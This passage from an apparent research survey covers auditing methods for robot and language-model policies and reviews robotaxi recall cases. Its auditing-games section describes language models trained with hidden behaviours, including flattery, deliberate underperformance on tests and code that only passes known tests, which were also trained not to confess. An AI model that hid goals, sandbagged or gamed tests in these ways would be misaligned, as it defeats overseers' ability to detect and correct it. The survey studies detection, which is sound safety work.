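In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from named SAE features. They kept a name, such as "bowl grasped", only if it was correct at least 90% of the time when the feature was active. The monitor tracks how long each feature stays on and how often it switches. The table compares its AUROC with that of a monitor using the full activations. They tested the LingBot-VLA policy on a two-armed robot.

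| Policy and tasks | Named features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| π0.5 on a physical arm, pot and lid on a stove | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5 on a physical arm, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

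Both monitors use internal signals, so the comparison shows that restricting the monitor to named features reduces accuracy only slightly. The study has no baseline that uses outputs or images, so it doesn't show that internal signals predict failures better than either. The OpenVLA test runs covered new starting arrangements and one new task per suite, but the scores combine them, so performance on the new tasks alone is unknown.

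The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because total run length alone would also score close to 1. A failed LIBERO run lasts until the time limit, while a successful one usually ends sooner. Ahmed and colleagues therefore compared how quickly each method raised an alarm. A rule that raised an alarm once a run had outlasted 95% of the successful ones did so 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, depending on the tasks. The named features raised it sooner, after 10 to 28 steps.

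However, most of these alarms detect a failure that is already under way. On OpenVLA, only 7% to 21% of alarms from one version of the monitor came before the failure began. The start of a failure is also sometimes defined by a deadline, the step by which 90% of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reached.

The scores are lower where run length is less predictive of failure. For LingBot-VLA, the team scored only the opening frames, in which length has no predictive value. On the physical arm, an operator stopped each failing run about two seconds after it went wrong, and the 95% intervals for both monitors include chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the physical-arm result to how little of each failure the recordings contain. As evidence, they cut the OpenVLA data to the same number of runs as on the physical arm, and the AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. Their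 explanation is plausible, but it implies that the high scores in simulation depend on letting a robot keep failing for a long time, which nobody would allow on a hospital ward.

The best of several alternative monitors caught 8 of the 11 stove failures, a median of two seconds before the operator stepped in. It also raised one false alarm in eight successful runs. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 2% to 47%.

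One of the study's checks suggests that camera images would make a strong baseline. Probes on the vision-language part of an untrained copy of π0.5 predicted facts about the stove task, such as whether the hand was holding an object, with a median AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.998 for the trained network. Much of the information was already in the images and joint readings the network received.

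### After a change of camera

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested whether a failure detector still works when the camera image changes. Covering part of the image lowered OpenVLA's success on five tasks from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear probe to recognise the steps just before a failure. On failed runs with the same covering, the probe's AUROC was 0.972, compared with 0.496 for a method that measured disagreement between actions sampled from slightly shifted images. When they displaced the image instead of covering it, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.689.

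Even the 0.972 result is weak evidence of how the probe would perform on new runs, because the training and test runs shared their tasks, starting arrangements and random seed. The study also has no elapsed-time baseline. With an ordinary camera image, the probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run. Mahato and Ren had set the threshold so that 5% of steps would exceed it, which can trigger alarms in far more than 5% of runs. Setting the threshold from the highest score in each run, as in the example with 19 runs, avoids this problem.

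These studies all use robot arms, so they don't show whether a detector trained in one building would work for a navigation robot in another. *SAFE* leaves open whether its detectors transfer between robots or from a simulator to a physical robot. An auditor can restore the limit on false alarms by recalibrating the threshold with successful runs at the new site, but the detector may still miss more failures than before.

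### Suppressing features to see whether they matter

A feature can predict failure without having any part in causing it, so testers also switch features off, with random features as a control.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for features whose activity changes at key moments in the hand's path, such as a grasp or a release. Switching off one of the top five such features in OpenVLA lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while switching off random features left it at 68.7%. Switching off features chosen only for being highly active lowered it to about 64%, so the timing of activity helped identify the features that mattered for success.

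In the action expert of π0.5, switching off a single top-ranked feature reduced success from 96.4% to between 0% and 15.2%, depending on the layer, while switching off random features left it at 73% to 96%. But switching off highly active features reduced success just as much as switching off those tied to events. The policy evidently needs these features to move properly, but this doesn't show that they represent a grasp or that they malfunction when a grasp fails.

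A correctly named feature may not have the expected effect when it is changed. When Ahmed and colleagues held π0.5's feature for moving in one direction at a high value, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%. The feature did predict the robot's next movement, as its name implied, but raising it to correct the robot would have had the opposite of the intended effect.

In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied a failure they call state hallucination, in which a robot carries on as if it had achieved something it has not. For example, the gripper closes without grasping anything, moves to the plate and opens. The team found SAE features that were more active in these failures than in other runs, then trained the policy to suppress the five most closely associated with hallucination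 and strengthen five associated with success.

On tasks from LIBERO-Plus, the share of OpenVLA's runs with a hallucination fell from 70% to 44%, and success rose from 26% to 58%. For π0.5 in simulated kitchens, hallucinations fell from 40% to 22.9%, and success rose from 41.9% to 54.3%. On a physical arm, the share of runs that succeeded without hallucinating rose by an average of 20 points.

These are large improvements, but the reported comparisons don't include the same training with random features or ordinary extra training on successful runs. A cruder way of choosing features, which ignored where in the image they were active, also raised average success from 34% to 42.7%. Some of the gain may come from the extra training itself, so the result is weaker evidence about the chosen features than the switching-off test by Jin and colleagues.

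### Using a detector before release

An auditor could use failure scores to decide which conditions to test next. With 1,000 simulated variations of a kitchen and time for 100 physical trials, the auditor might run 70 trials on the variations with the highest scores and choose the other 30 at random. The random trials would show whether a low score means few failures and give an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate. The studies above don't test whether this finds more faults than choosing conditions by judgement.

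Features can also help group failures by apparent cause, if the auditor checks for task difficulty here too. Rogers and colleagues found a feature that was strongly active when the arm stalled near an object. Of the 30 runs where it was most active, 29 failed, and they came from four tasks, which makes the feature a useful lead. Three other features also had 29 failures in their 30 most active runs, but all of those runs came from the moka-pot task, where 30 random runs would include about 26 failures.

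Written explanations are even less reliable. Ahmed and colleagues used a language model to write a short diagnosis of each failure from the monitor's record. The diagnosis named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, while a fixed rule applied to the same record was right in 16. It is safer to group failures first by what a camera can confirm, such as a gripper closing without grasping an object, and then look for features that distinguish cases within a group.

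The third use is to check a monitor that will run on the deployed robot. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, the monitor triggers a recovery attempt, and only 29 of 30,000 simulated runs failed without triggering one. A monitor that interrupted every run would score even better, and the study notes that the figure doesn't show how often the intervention was necessary. An auditor should therefore compare runs with the monitor, runs without it, and runs with the same number of interruptions at random times. The test should also account for the robot's stopping time, since a half-second warning is too short for an arm that takes a second to stop.

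The training labels also determine which failures a monitor learns to detect. Most of these detectors are trained on whether a run completed its task, so a delivery run counts as a success even if the robot knocks over a glass along the way. Such labels miss the rough handling that Fan and colleagues recorded. A monitor meant to prevent harm needs training runs labelled for harm. It also needs retesting whenever the developer retrains the policy, because new weights change the activations that the monitor takes as input.

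## Experiments on the auditing tools and on the people who use them

Testers can score a failure detector against runs that failed, but they cannot score an explanation the same way, because nobody knows for certain why an ordinary policy turned left. Many papers offer a persuasive example instead. For instance, a heat map highlights a fire extinguisher, the researchers move the extinguisher, and the robot follows it. This shows that the method found one shortcut, but not how many others it missed or how often it highlights harmless things.

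An experimenter can measure how well an auditing tool and its users find a fault by planting one. Suppose ten navigation policies learn to steer by a fire extinguisher because one is always beside the goal in their training data, and ten others learn from data without that link. An auditor who doesn't know which is which examines all twenty with the tool. If the auditor flags eight of the faulty policies and six of the sound ones, the tool has little value, even though any of the eight would look convincing as a single example in a paper. The experiment also needs auditors who work without the tool, since they might do just as well with ordinary tests.

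### Maps from a scrambled network

The simplest check is to replace a network's learned weights with random numbers and see whether its attribution maps change. They should change if they explain what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this check on trained image classifiers. They computed attribution maps, which they call saliency maps, then randomized the weights layer by layer from the output down and computed the maps again.

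Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however many layers were scrambled. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained network. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

Integrated gradients, one of the two methods that Makowski and colleagues used on navigators, gave a mixed result. A viewer could still make out the bird after the team had scrambled several blocks of the network. But the rank correlation between the new scores and the original ones, with positive and negative signs included, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The method multiplies the gradients by the input, so the bird's outline survives even when the gradients are meaningless. An auditor who looks only at the bright areas could mistake a random network's map for an explanation.

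*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the images used. When an image contains a single object, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. The study therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. Because a method's results on other images are a poor guide, an auditor should repeat the test on the policy and scenes being audited.

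*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the test from classifiers to object detectors, and an auditor could apply it to a VLA by scrambling the action expert's weights. The attention maps that Zhang and colleagues compared with their ISS method would fail, because they come from the image encoder and would not change.

### A hospital tag as the planted cue

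A map that depends on the network can still fail to reveal a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so a network that estimated bone age could get the answer from the tag. They also used a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and pictures of dogs.

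To confirm each fault, they added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to another class. A network counted as faulty if it switched to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. A clean network had to switch less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They then compared each attribution map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. The score is 1 for identical maps and near 0 for unrelated ones. All the pictures used for this table contain the tag.

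| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, clean network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag both in faulty networks and in clean networks, which ignore it, so an auditor who suspects the tag will find support either way. With the dog pictures, the maps highlight the tag almost equally, and the plain gradient map highlights it slightly more in the clean network. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence until someone removes the tag and sees whether the answer changes, but it is a reason to run that test.

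None of the methods reliably revealed that a network depended on the blurred background. This is a concern for robots because their networks may well use the lighting or the camera's viewpoint as a shortcut. Viewpoint affects the whole image, so a map has no single region to highlight.

An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without it. The team compared maps from faulty and clean networks for such pictures and concluded that the maps give no warning of the fault. But for three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which the paper's own scale classes as weak, so the maps did differ. This difference is of little practical use because an auditor has no clean version of the network to compare with, and two clean networks might differ as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation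 methods may detect unsuspected cues.

### Two hundred people and a faulty classifier

The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible false cues and did not warn the others.

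Participants saw the predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: a SmoothGrad map, a list of the training pictures that most influenced the prediction, or TCAV scores, which measure how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, matters for a class. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Clean, warned | Faulty, warned |
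|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group given both a warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier. Without a warning, the maps and TCAV lowered the median rating for the faulty classifier from 4 to 3 and left the clean one at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a release panel with that level of doubt might well go ahead. The training pictures lowered trust in both classifiers equally, so they didn't help people tell the two apart.

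TCAV can only score concepts that someone has chosen in advance, so it helps auditors confirm a suspicion but can't point them to a concept they haven't thought of.

Adebayo and colleagues cite five earlier studies, including one by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, as evidence that practitioners and researchers struggle to use explanations to find false cues. They also cite a large experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which attribution maps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training pictures did. That comparison is worth copying, because a map may look useful only when compared with no information.

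People who assess robots have much more to work with than dog pictures and a rating scale. An equivalent study for robots would give every assessor the same videos and test results, give half of them heat maps as well, and include policies with and without a planted shortcut. It should count sound policies that assessors reject as well as faulty ones they approve, because otherwise a tool that makes people suspicious of every policy would seem to work.

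### Auditing games with language models

In an auditing game, experimenters train a language model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games played by human teams. In one, three of four teams found a hidden objective. In the other, teams that could query the models but not inspect their internals failed to identify which models were deliberately underperforming in tests. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the investigator.

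The benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, which range from flattery to a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that describe it. All were also trained not to confess, by either a weaker or a stronger method. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. This criterion is generous, and it would help to know how often ten guesses succeed without access to the model.

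With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three tools that require no access to the model's internals raised its success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. One has the model continue a raw text, another has it write the user's next message, and the third has it finish an answer whose opening words are fixed. For each tool, a helper model writes many varied prompts. When the agent wrote its own prompts for the same three techniques, its success rate was about 35%, so the gain came from the variety of prompts.

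Tools that read or change activations did less well. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than without them. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed false leads.

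Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, though two of the prompting tools reached 15. In another case, the hidden behaviour was writing code that only passes the known tests. The features clearly concerned the input and output formats of programming problems, which was the right clue, but the agent still failed to guess the behaviour. This case would be counted as a success in an experiment that stops once a tool has produced a relevant feature.

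The ranking of these tools may not carry over to robots, because the best ones need a model that writes text and most VLAs output only movements. The nearest equivalent for robots is probably a program that generates many varied scenes and instructions, as the perturbation benchmarks do. Researchers would need to test whether it also outperforms activation-based tools.

### Predicting the effect of a change

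Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect. Training a model on one narrow habit can leave content in its activations that is unrelated to the current prompt, and a tool can simply pick out that content. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted.

Researchers ran language models 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator flagged unexpected behaviour, edited the prompt and ran the model again. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short program's output in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

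Each experiment tested a claim, such as "renaming the variables would change this behaviour". The claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. Another AI model, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also query an interpretability tool up to five times. The tools were sparse autoencoders, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) and a natural-language autoencoder (a model that describes an activation in words).

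The table gives AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same with more queries, other settings and a second target model.

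The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely linked them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 cases where the edited part caused the behaviour, and found that the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated this in only 3. The autoencoder's descriptions also made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% for those that didn't. An auditor influenced in the same way would miss more real causes.

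This is good evidence against relying on activation readings alone, but it doesn't apply to the interventions described earlier, including the patching tests on π0.5. The study excluded patching and steering because they come close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict.

Another difference that could favour the tools is that robot trials take longer to repeat. Anyone with access to a language model can edit the prompt and get the answer in seconds, whereas moving a can and repeating a physical trial may take an hour, so a tool that predicted the result would save much more work. A video of a robot arm may also reveal less about the causes of the robot's behaviour than a conversation reveals about a language model's, which would leave more for a tool to add. The same design could test this by comparing a predictor that sees only the video and the robot's movements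 with one that also has the tool.

### Shortcuts planted in robot arms

*When Listening Becomes Easier* describes an experiment that planted a shortcut in the training data of vision-language-action models (VLAs). The data contained two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera viewpoint. The team then swapped the viewpoints and counted how often the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl paired with the viewpoint in training than to the bowl specified in the instruction. They tested seven models with small, medium and large differences between the viewpoints.

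SmolVLA never took the shortcut, although it is much smaller than π0 and π0.5. Replacing its vision-language model with the one π0 uses produced the SmolVLA variant most prone to shortcuts. So an auditor can't tell from the training data alone whether a policy has learned a shortcut.

The study also proposes an internal measure, the action margin, which requires no rollouts:

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

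Here h is the policy's final activations for its first movement in a swapped scene. The vector c_task is the average activations for the training combination with the same instruction as the swapped scene, and c_cue is the average for the other training combination, which has the same viewpoint. The margin is −1 if h equals c_task, 1 if it equals c_cue, and 0 if it is equally far from both.

Across the 21 combinations of model and viewpoint, the rank correlation between the margin and the shortcut rate was 0.83, so the two measures put about nine in ten pairs of combinations in the same order. This is better evidence for an internal measure than a striking example would be, because the right answer was known for every combination. An auditor would still want to know whether comparing the predicted movements directly would work as well, since the final activations are only one step away from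 them.

The margin also has the same weakness as TCAV. Nobody can compute c_cue without first suspecting the viewpoint.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* tests a similar planted cue on a physical arm. In training, instructions for red targets always came with the left camera view, and instructions for blue targets with the right. In the same study, linear probes identified viewpoint, lighting and sensor noise from an ordinary policy's activations with 64.4% accuracy, where chance was 21.7%. Only trials with the views swapped can show whether the policy followed these cues.

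A third study uses inputs and outputs alone. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, examine three shortcuts in π0.5: reaching for whatever is near the wrist camera, grasping a bowl when the instruction is to push it, and lifting after the gripper has closed on nothing. Their GroundFscore combines changes that should alter the action with changes that should not:

GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

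R is how much the action changes when it should stay the same, relative to the size of the correct action. S is the share of the required change that the policy makes when the action should change. A policy with S = 0.5 and R = 0.3 scores 0.58. A policy that ignores its input has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero, whereas it would pass a test that used only paraphrases or dimmed lights.

The team scored eight versions of the policy on 100 recorded moments and then ran physical trials. The basic version had a visual score of 0.28, and a nearby object diverted the arm in 68% of trials. The best version scored 0.62, and the arm was diverted in 20% of trials. Across all eight versions, a higher visual score always went with a lower rate of diversion, and the score for empty grasps was just as consistent. One would expect a less consistent pattern given 95% margins of about 0.04 on the scores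 and 11 to 14 percentage points on the failure rates, though shared test items could explain some of the consistency.

The policies with high visual scores had also trained on images with inserted distractors, the same kind of change that the score uses. The score may track failures less closely for shortcuts that neither the training nor the edits covered. A blind trial would test this by having one team plant a shortcut and giving another team only the policy and a fixed amount of time to find it.

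### A navigator's written reasons

Some navigation models write a reason for each move, which seems to let auditors skip inspecting the model's internals. Raccagni, Rawal and colleagues (2026) built one in *ExplaiNavility*. At each step, it chooses one of the places it can go next and writes a sentence such as "Go right towards the sofa."

A small classifier picks the next place from the network's activations, and the language model writes the sentence separately, so the sentence doesn't affect the choice. It can't affect later steps either, because the navigator's record of the trip contains only images. The sentence could still reflect the same internal computation as the choice, but the training gives little reason to expect this. The example sentences came from another model, Gemma 3, which received two successive views and described the movement between them in a fixed form. They state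 which way the robot went and what was there, but not why it went that way.

In one example in the paper, the two outputs disagree at the end of the route. The action label is "Stop", but the sentence, whose fixed form has no wording for stopping, is "Go forward towards the hot tub".

Raccagni and colleagues report that training with explanations raised success in unfamiliar buildings from 64% to 67%. Success varied by about that much between Karim and colleagues' three training runs of the same model. Raccagni and colleagues' version without explanations also ended closer to the goal on average. Even a real improvement would show only that the explanations are useful for training, because the paper evaluates navigation and doesn't test whether the explanations reflect the model's decisions.

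The reasoning a model writes before it answers can also mislead. Karvonen and colleagues asked a language model to choose two shows from a list and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When they moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs. They also asked models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other models, which used them to predict the effect of an edit. Explanations from models without special training didn't help. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because these explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

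Testers can check a navigation model's stated reasons in the same way. At 100 junctions where the stated reason names an object, the tester covers that object in the camera image and records whether the robot's turn changes. The tester then repeats the test at the same junctions, covering a different object of similar size instead. If the turn changes in 40 cases for the named objects and 38 for the others, the stated reasons are almost no guide to what the robot relies on. For a model such as AwareVLN, which can write its reasoning before it acts, the tester can also change "left" to "right" in the text and see whether the robot's turn changes to match.

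## What the record of deployed systems shows

Faults discovered after a robot enters service got past any checks its developer ran. Driverless taxis have the fullest public record of such faults. In the United States, companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which also publishes manufacturers' recall reports.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, equipped its robotaxis with cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a map with labelled lane edges. Separate programs detected objects, predicted their paths, planned the car's own path and classified collisions. The prediction program was a deep network, but engineers could read its output, a path for each tracked object. Investigators could therefore look up what the system had registered at each moment. Most VLAs and camera-only navigators keep no such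 record, so the same kind of fault would be harder to trace in them.

### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal walked through the lane of an approaching, unoccupied Cruise car and stopped in the next lane. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath.

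Cruise (2024) released a partly redacted analysis of the causes by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute, but the tracking became intermittent after the Nissan hit her. Just before the second impact, the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. One camera showed her legs the whole time. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle malfunction.

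Exponent found no broken sensor or software malfunction. The error that mattered was that the system misjudged the woman's position. Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have changed what the car did after the impact, because the collision software treated everything other than vehicles the same way. A test that scored only how reliably the system recognised pedestrians would have missed this fault, but a trial with a dummy lying in front of the bumper might have exposed it. Engineers could have run that trial without inspecting the networks' activations, because "side impact" was an output they could read.

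Exponent also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the Cruise car had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, but its own figures make this hard to accept. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and a braking command as late as 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the second impact. That left the software about 2.1 seconds to react. Exponent's claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, because drivers typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

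In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) also criticises the car's behaviour before the impact. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its prediction program predicted that she would clear the lane in time. She did, but the car did not allow for her turning back when traffic blocked her way.

Little is public about Cruise's earlier tests, and Exponent was not assigned to review the company's wider safety processes. Koopman notes that staff described tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Staff made these remarks after the collision, so they don't establish what Cruise had tested, but people who consider a scenario unrealistic are unlikely to write a test for it.

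Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the company said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. This is evidence about only one event, and Cruise has since closed, so experience on the road can't show how the update would have handled other collisions.

The car moved because its designers had chosen pulling over as the safe response to many problems. Staying put can also cause trouble. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, mention that robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, froze during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 and blocked other cars. An auditor should therefore test a robot's fallback behaviour as thoroughly as its normal task, including where stopping is the wrong response, as when a hospital cart halts in front of a fire door.

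### Gates and chains

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns cars that drove into chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA asked about seven such collisions from December 2022 to April 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more. Nobody was hurt.

The report attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the software responded, so the cars may have failed to detect the barriers, or detected them and kept going. Testing for detection failures requires thin and unusual barriers in many kinds of light, while testing for response failures requires checking what the planner does with a barrier already on its list of objects.

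Waymo had identified these collisions as an area for improvement and was working on software updates before NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. The cars stayed in service meanwhile. The improved software reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, and Waymo filed the recall in May 2025. An auditor who follows only recall notices would have learned of the weakness more than four months after the repair and more than two years after the first of these collisions.

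Waymo states that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no collision rate from before or after the update. It also doesn't describe its pre-release tests, so it is unclear whether Waymo left out chains or included them and accepted the result. For an indoor robot, the obvious counterpart is a belt barrier or a cord across a corridor, and both are easy to add to a perturbation test.

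### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause. The software had long included a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, and the older feature made the car drive on.

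The feature that moved the car had caused no known trouble of this kind until another part of the system changed. Retesting only prediction accuracy after the update could have missed the problem. The same applies to a robot whose planner and VLA come from different developers, because an update to one can change how the other behaves.

The violations were also rare. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA estimates that the fleet drives about two million miles a week, so it received about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Waymo's safety chief told CBS News that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). If that was also true in the autumn, the cars received fewer than one citation per thousand encounters. The real violation rate was higher, since many violations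 bring no citation, but a test with a few dozen staged stops could easily have found no violations.

An internal signal might have helped here. Engineers could have replayed recorded bus encounters through the old and new releases and counted how often each one registered the car as blocking the bus. A jump in that count would have been a warning even if the car stayed still in most of the replays. Waymo didn't say in its report whether it made such a comparison. In a VLA, engineers would have to find this signal in the activations and check that it influences the movement before they could count it.

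Waymo noticed the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September, and by 17 November it had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars. The new version was supposed to prioritize staying still for a bus over getting out of its way. Waymo says it validated the update before installing it.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. The immediate cause of the Waymo violation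 was the assistant's wrong answer, unlike in the recall, and a test of the software alone would not have covered it. If a robot can call on a remote operator, the trial should include real operators with the same view and the same time to answer as they would have in service.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo reported the repair complete. The inquiry has not yet established why. The original fault may have persisted in some situations, or the later violations may have had causes that the first repair didn't address. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo and the Austin school district discussed collecting data on the buses' light patterns after the recall, which suggests that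 recognising the signals was part of the problem.

Two more recalls in 2026 concern situations that the software handled badly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might detect a flooded lane on faster roads and slow down without stopping. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could enter motorway construction zones at speed, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because the software prioritised avoiding other hazards. According to NHTSA, while Waymo worked on repairs, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps in the first case, and restricted motorway driving in the second. A hospital could similarly keep a robot out of one corridor until its developer has fixed a fault that occurs there.

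### What crash rates add

These cases come from Waymo's fleet, which had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. A list of faults from that many miles doesn't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. In a peer-reviewed study published in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

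Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance, and they are much better evidence of safe driving than any simulator score. But Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and the figures for human drivers are partly estimates because many minor crashes are never reported to the police. Deaths are too rare to compare at this mileage, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation shows. The results also combine many software versions, so they don't establish that the next release will be as safe.

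A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. None of the school-bus violations in the recall led to a collision, so they would not have affected the comparison. Waymo says it is safer than human drivers around school buses. Checking that claim requires the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for both Waymo and human drivers. Neither the estimate that human drivers pass stopped buses 42 million times a year nationwide (Education Week, 2026) nor Waymo's "thousands" of weekly encounters provides that rate.

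### Who would know about a failure indoors

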